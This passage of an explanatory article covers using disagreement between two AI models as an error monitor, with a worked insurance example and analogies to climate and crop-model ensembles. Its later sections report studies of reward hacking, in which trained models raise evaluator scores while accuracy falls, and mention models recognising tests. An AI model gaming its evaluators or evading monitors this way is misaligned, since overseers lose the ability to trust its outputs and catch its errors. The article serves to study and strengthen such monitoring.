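The correlation could plausibly rise that far. Suppose that both models get the same 16 per cent of the new decisions wrong, perhaps because a rule has changed since their training, and that the rest are like the old ones. Each model's error rate is then about 20 per cent, and the error correlation is about 0.83. Something similar happened with crop models in very wet conditions, where their predictions were close together and nearly all too optimistic.

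High error rates among agreed answers also occur in practice. On three of the data sets that Gorbett and colleagues used, 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false, after the usual adjustment for how many claims the models accepted.

### Choosing a checker by its measured errors

A developer should choose a checker by running several candidates on decisions with known answers and counting how many of the system's errors each one exposes. For both language models and climate models, a model's family is only a rough guide to which errors it shares with other models, so it cannot replace this test.

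A checker whose errors are less correlated with the system's can still be more expensive to use. Suppose the insurer could use a less accurate checker, with an error rate of 10 per cent and an error correlation of 0.1. It would catch about 385 of the system's 500 errors instead of 332, but flag 1,269 decisions instead of 665. Whether catching about 50 more errors is worth about 600 more reviews depends on the cost of a wrong decision.

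When errors are rare, this test needs many decisions with known correct answers. In 1,000 decisions, the original pair would make only about 17 joint errors. Even if the developer knew both error rates exactly, chance could put the estimated correlation anywhere between about 0.15 and 0.5. The developer also needs to include difficult and recent cases, since a correlation measured on routine ones may understate the correlation on the cases that matter most.

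### Recording normal disagreement for each type of task

A developer can learn little from an alarm rate without knowing what rate is normal for that kind of task. Wheat models, for example, agreed most closely near 20°C and less in hotter and cooler seasons, so a spread that is normal in a hot season could be unusual in a season near 20°C.

Recording the disagreement rate separately for each task prevents false alarms caused by a change in the mix of tasks. Suppose two models disagree on 2 per cent of address checks and 20 per cent of legal questions. If legal questions rise from 10 to 30 per cent of the workload and the rest are address checks, the overall disagreement rate nearly doubles, from 3.8 to 7.4 per cent, even though the rate for each task is unchanged.

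The developer should also run each model several times on the same inputs. If a language model often contradicts itself on a task, random variation may explain much of its disagreement with a checker, as it did for climate models' disagreement about rainfall trends.

With a baseline, unusually low disagreement can also be a warning. In familiar conditions, the insurer's weekly count of flags would usually vary by chance between about 615 and 715, so a count of 480 is clearly abnormal. But if the error correlation had risen to 0.79 instead of 0.85, the count would have stayed normal even though the errors had quadrupled.

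### Checking answers on which the models agree

Monitoring by disagreement also requires people to check a random sample of decisions, including some on which the models agree. Weather forecasters score their ensembles every day, including days when the forecasts differ little. When climate models wrongly agreed on rising humidity, only measurements exposed the error.

Suppose that the insurer can afford 400 reviews a week and divides them equally. The expected number of errors is:

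| | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| In 200 flagged decisions | 100 | 100 |
| In 200 unflagged decisions | 4 | 37 |

In normal weeks, checking unflagged decisions looks like a waste of time. But it is the only part of the review that reveals the change. It also lets the insurer estimate the system's overall error rate:

$$e = d f + (1-d)\,a$$

Here $d$ is the share of decisions flagged, $f$ the share of reviewed flags on which the system was wrong, and $a$ the share of sampled unflagged decisions on which it was wrong. In the unfamiliar conditions, the formula gives $0.048 \times 0.5 + 0.952 \times 0.185$, or 20 per cent.

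With a sample of 200, the insurer can detect only large changes in the error rate. Four errors in 200 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 per cent, so the insurer would need a larger sample, or several weeks of reviews, to notice the rate among unflagged decisions doubling from 1.8 per cent.

Reviewers must compare answers case by case, because matching totals can hide large differences. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), six language models marked defects in documents that people had labelled. Three of the models came close to the human defect rate overall, but they flagged different documents. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the best model's agreement with the human labels was 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the people.

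Reviewers also make mistakes, and a wrong human label can make two correct models look as if they share an error. A second person should check any case where both models contradict the first reviewer. This kind of check removed the apparent shared failures on Chen's maths problems. Reviewers should give their own answers before they see the models', just as the wheat modellers first simulated yields without seeing the harvests.

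### Setting thresholds by review capacity

If people cannot review every flag, the developer has to rank them. A yes-or-no comparison gives no ranking, but many models can also output a probability to rank flags by. For written answers, developers can use cross-model perplexity, which Gorbett and Jana designed to work with existing systems unchanged. The developer can then set the threshold to produce only as many flags as reviewers can handle.

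As with weather forecasts, many large errors will fall below the threshold even if disagreement ranks cases well. Setting the threshold by capacity controls reviewers' workload, but estimating how many errors remain requires the random sample.

The developer can also use some of the reviews to check agreed answers that look doubtful for other reasons. Gorbett and colleagues ranked claims that two models had both accepted by how close the less certain probe was to its decision threshold. Of the 10 per cent closest to the threshold, 23 per cent were false, compared with 10 per cent of a random selection. The developer will find more errors this way than by reviewing answers at random, but must leave these reviews out of the estimate of $a$, which would otherwise be too high.

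False alarms waste reviewers' time, and they can also make the system lose correct work if it reacts to them automatically. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested this by labelling correct reasoning steps as either high-confidence or low-confidence. In Llama, 82 per cent of correct work survived with the high-confidence label and 69 per cent with the low-confidence label. In Phi-4, the shares were 94 and 76 per cent. When the prompt with the low-confidence label also told the models to reconsider, Llama went back on correct work in 92 per cent of cases. Half of all flags in the insurance example are false alarms, so it would be safer to send flags to a person than to tell the system to try again.

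The people affected by errors should have a say in the threshold. Guan and colleagues recommend that ecosystem modellers agree on scenarios, performance measures and uncertainty requirements with the people who will use the results. A single threshold would treat all errors alike, but for an insurer, wrongly refusing a claim for urgent treatment may be much worse than wrongly paying for a lost suitcase.

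### Repeating the measurements after a change

Updating either model can change the error rates and the correlation between the two models' errors, so the developer has to measure these again after each update. After groups revised how their wheat models handle heat, the models agreed more closely at new sites, but the mean of their predictions was no more accurate. If disagreement falls after an update, an AI developer could likewise conclude that the models have become more accurate when they have only become more similar.

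Updating both models may also make them more alike. The leaderboard study by Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among more capable models, as did 2025 work by Goel and colleagues that Gorbett and colleagues cite. After the updates, the checker may therefore expose a smaller share of the system's errors than before, even if both models make fewer errors.

A threshold for a disagreement monitor, like a forecaster's correction for spread, is sound only while the models keep making similar errors, so the developer needs to recheck it when the models are updated or given new tasks. The developer can use a fixed set of checked decisions to compare old and new versions, but also needs to add recent cases, or the set will gradually stop resembling the system's actual work.

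### Checks that do not rely on disagreement

A developer can measure directly how unusual an input is. For an input described by several numbers $x$, with average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in past data, the Mahalanobis distance $d$ is given by

$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

For a single number, the Mahalanobis distance is how far the number is from the average, in standard deviations. For several numbers, it also accounts for how they usually vary together. If two quantities have a correlation of 0.9, the distance is 2.1 when both are two standard deviations above average, but 8.9 when one is two above and the other two below. The weather before the French wheat harvest of 2016 was an unusual combination of this kind.

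The calculation takes little compute and doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it tests only whether inputs are unfamiliar. It would miss a change in the rules if the insurance claims still looked the same, and it would flag unusual claims that the system handles correctly. Gorbett and colleagues applied the distance to two models' internal states to find false statements that both models had accepted. The AUROC was almost 0.9 on simple factual statements but about 0.5, no better than chance, on yes-or-no reading questions.

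Planted cases, which the developer mixes in with real ones, have known answers. They can reveal an error that every model makes, and the developer gets the result immediately. But people have to write and check the cases, which only test for problems that somebody thought of. If the insurer planted 200 familiar claims, the system would get about 10 wrong both before and after the unfamiliar claims arrived, so the planted claims would not reveal errors on the unfamiliar ones. Planted cases also need to look real. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses the related problem of models recognising that they are in a test, and combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits.

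Outcomes are the most direct check, when they are available. A program either runs or fails, and a customer may complain about a wrong decision. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find previously unknown failures from the way users respond. This can uncover problems that no test was designed to find, but only after the model has made a mistake and users have noticed it. Some decisions also prevent the outcome from being observed. If a bank's system refuses a loan, the bank never learns whether the customer would have repaid it.

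### Where the comparison with forecasting breaks down

AI developers can check their systems' outputs much sooner than climate scientists can check a projection for 2080. They can test code within minutes and pay experts to review a legal answer the same day. They can also rerun a model on the same input, whereas a farmer cannot repeat a season. Developers of a heavily used system could therefore build up a record of when its models agreed and when they were wrong, closer to the record available for weather forecasts than for climate projections, as long as they don't replace the models before the record is long enough to use.

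A more serious difference is that an AI model can adapt to its checkers, whereas weather does not adapt to forecasts. If developers train the model to satisfy its checkers, the training rewards any wrong answer that the checkers accept.

Research on reward models shows how this happens. A reward model scores answers, and developers train another model to write answers with high scores. In reward hacking, the scores rise but the answers don't improve to match. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) summarises early work on combining several reward models into an ensemble. Studies from 2023 by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles often reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that some failures remained because every reward model shared them. Ensembles worked better when their members already differed before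 being trained as reward models.

Afrin and Shihab calculated how much shared errors matter when a system writes $K$ answers and selects the one with the highest average score from several judges. If the judges' errors average zero and are no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution, the selected answer's score exceeds its true quality, on average, by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}, \qquad v = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

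where $\sigma$ is the typical error of one judge and $n_{\text{eff}}$ the effective number of judges. With one answer the limit is zero, because nothing has been selected. With 32 answers and $\sigma = 1$, it is 2.6 for one judge and 1.2 for five independent judges. If the five judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 2.0, and even unlimited judges would lower it only to 1.9. These are upper limits, and in simulations the actual overstatement was at most 56 per cent of them.

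Disagreement gives no warning of an error that raises every judge's score equally. In a test on school maths problems, Afrin and Shihab found that five judges selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge. Penalising answers on which the judges disagreed was not clearly better than averaging their scores. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3 per cent of the problems per attempt, so the test is weak evidence about stronger systems.

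*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding unbiased reward models reduces reward hacking, but notes that developers often build all their reward models from the same base model, which can give them the same errors.

Using evaluators from different model families does not solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a small model trained on school maths problems and rewarded when an evaluator model judged its answers correct. Without access to the correct answers, the model's accuracy first rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent, but with much longer training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising. An ensemble of four evaluators from different families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still fell as the reward rose.

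Known answers helped more than additional evaluators. When the experimenters gave a single evaluator the right answer for 10 per cent of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1 per cent it declined only slightly. This suggests that a few reliable answers can correct errors that several models share. However, the experiment covered only the training of one small model on problems with clear answers, so it does not show that 1 per cent would be enough for a deployed monitor.

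Developers can avoid some of this pressure by not training a system on the verdicts of the models that will later monitor it. But if they test 32 versions of the system and release the one that raises the fewest alarms, they may still select the version whose errors those models are least able to detect. To find out whether it is more accurate than the others, they can compare the versions on decisions that humans have checked, including those that raised no alarm.
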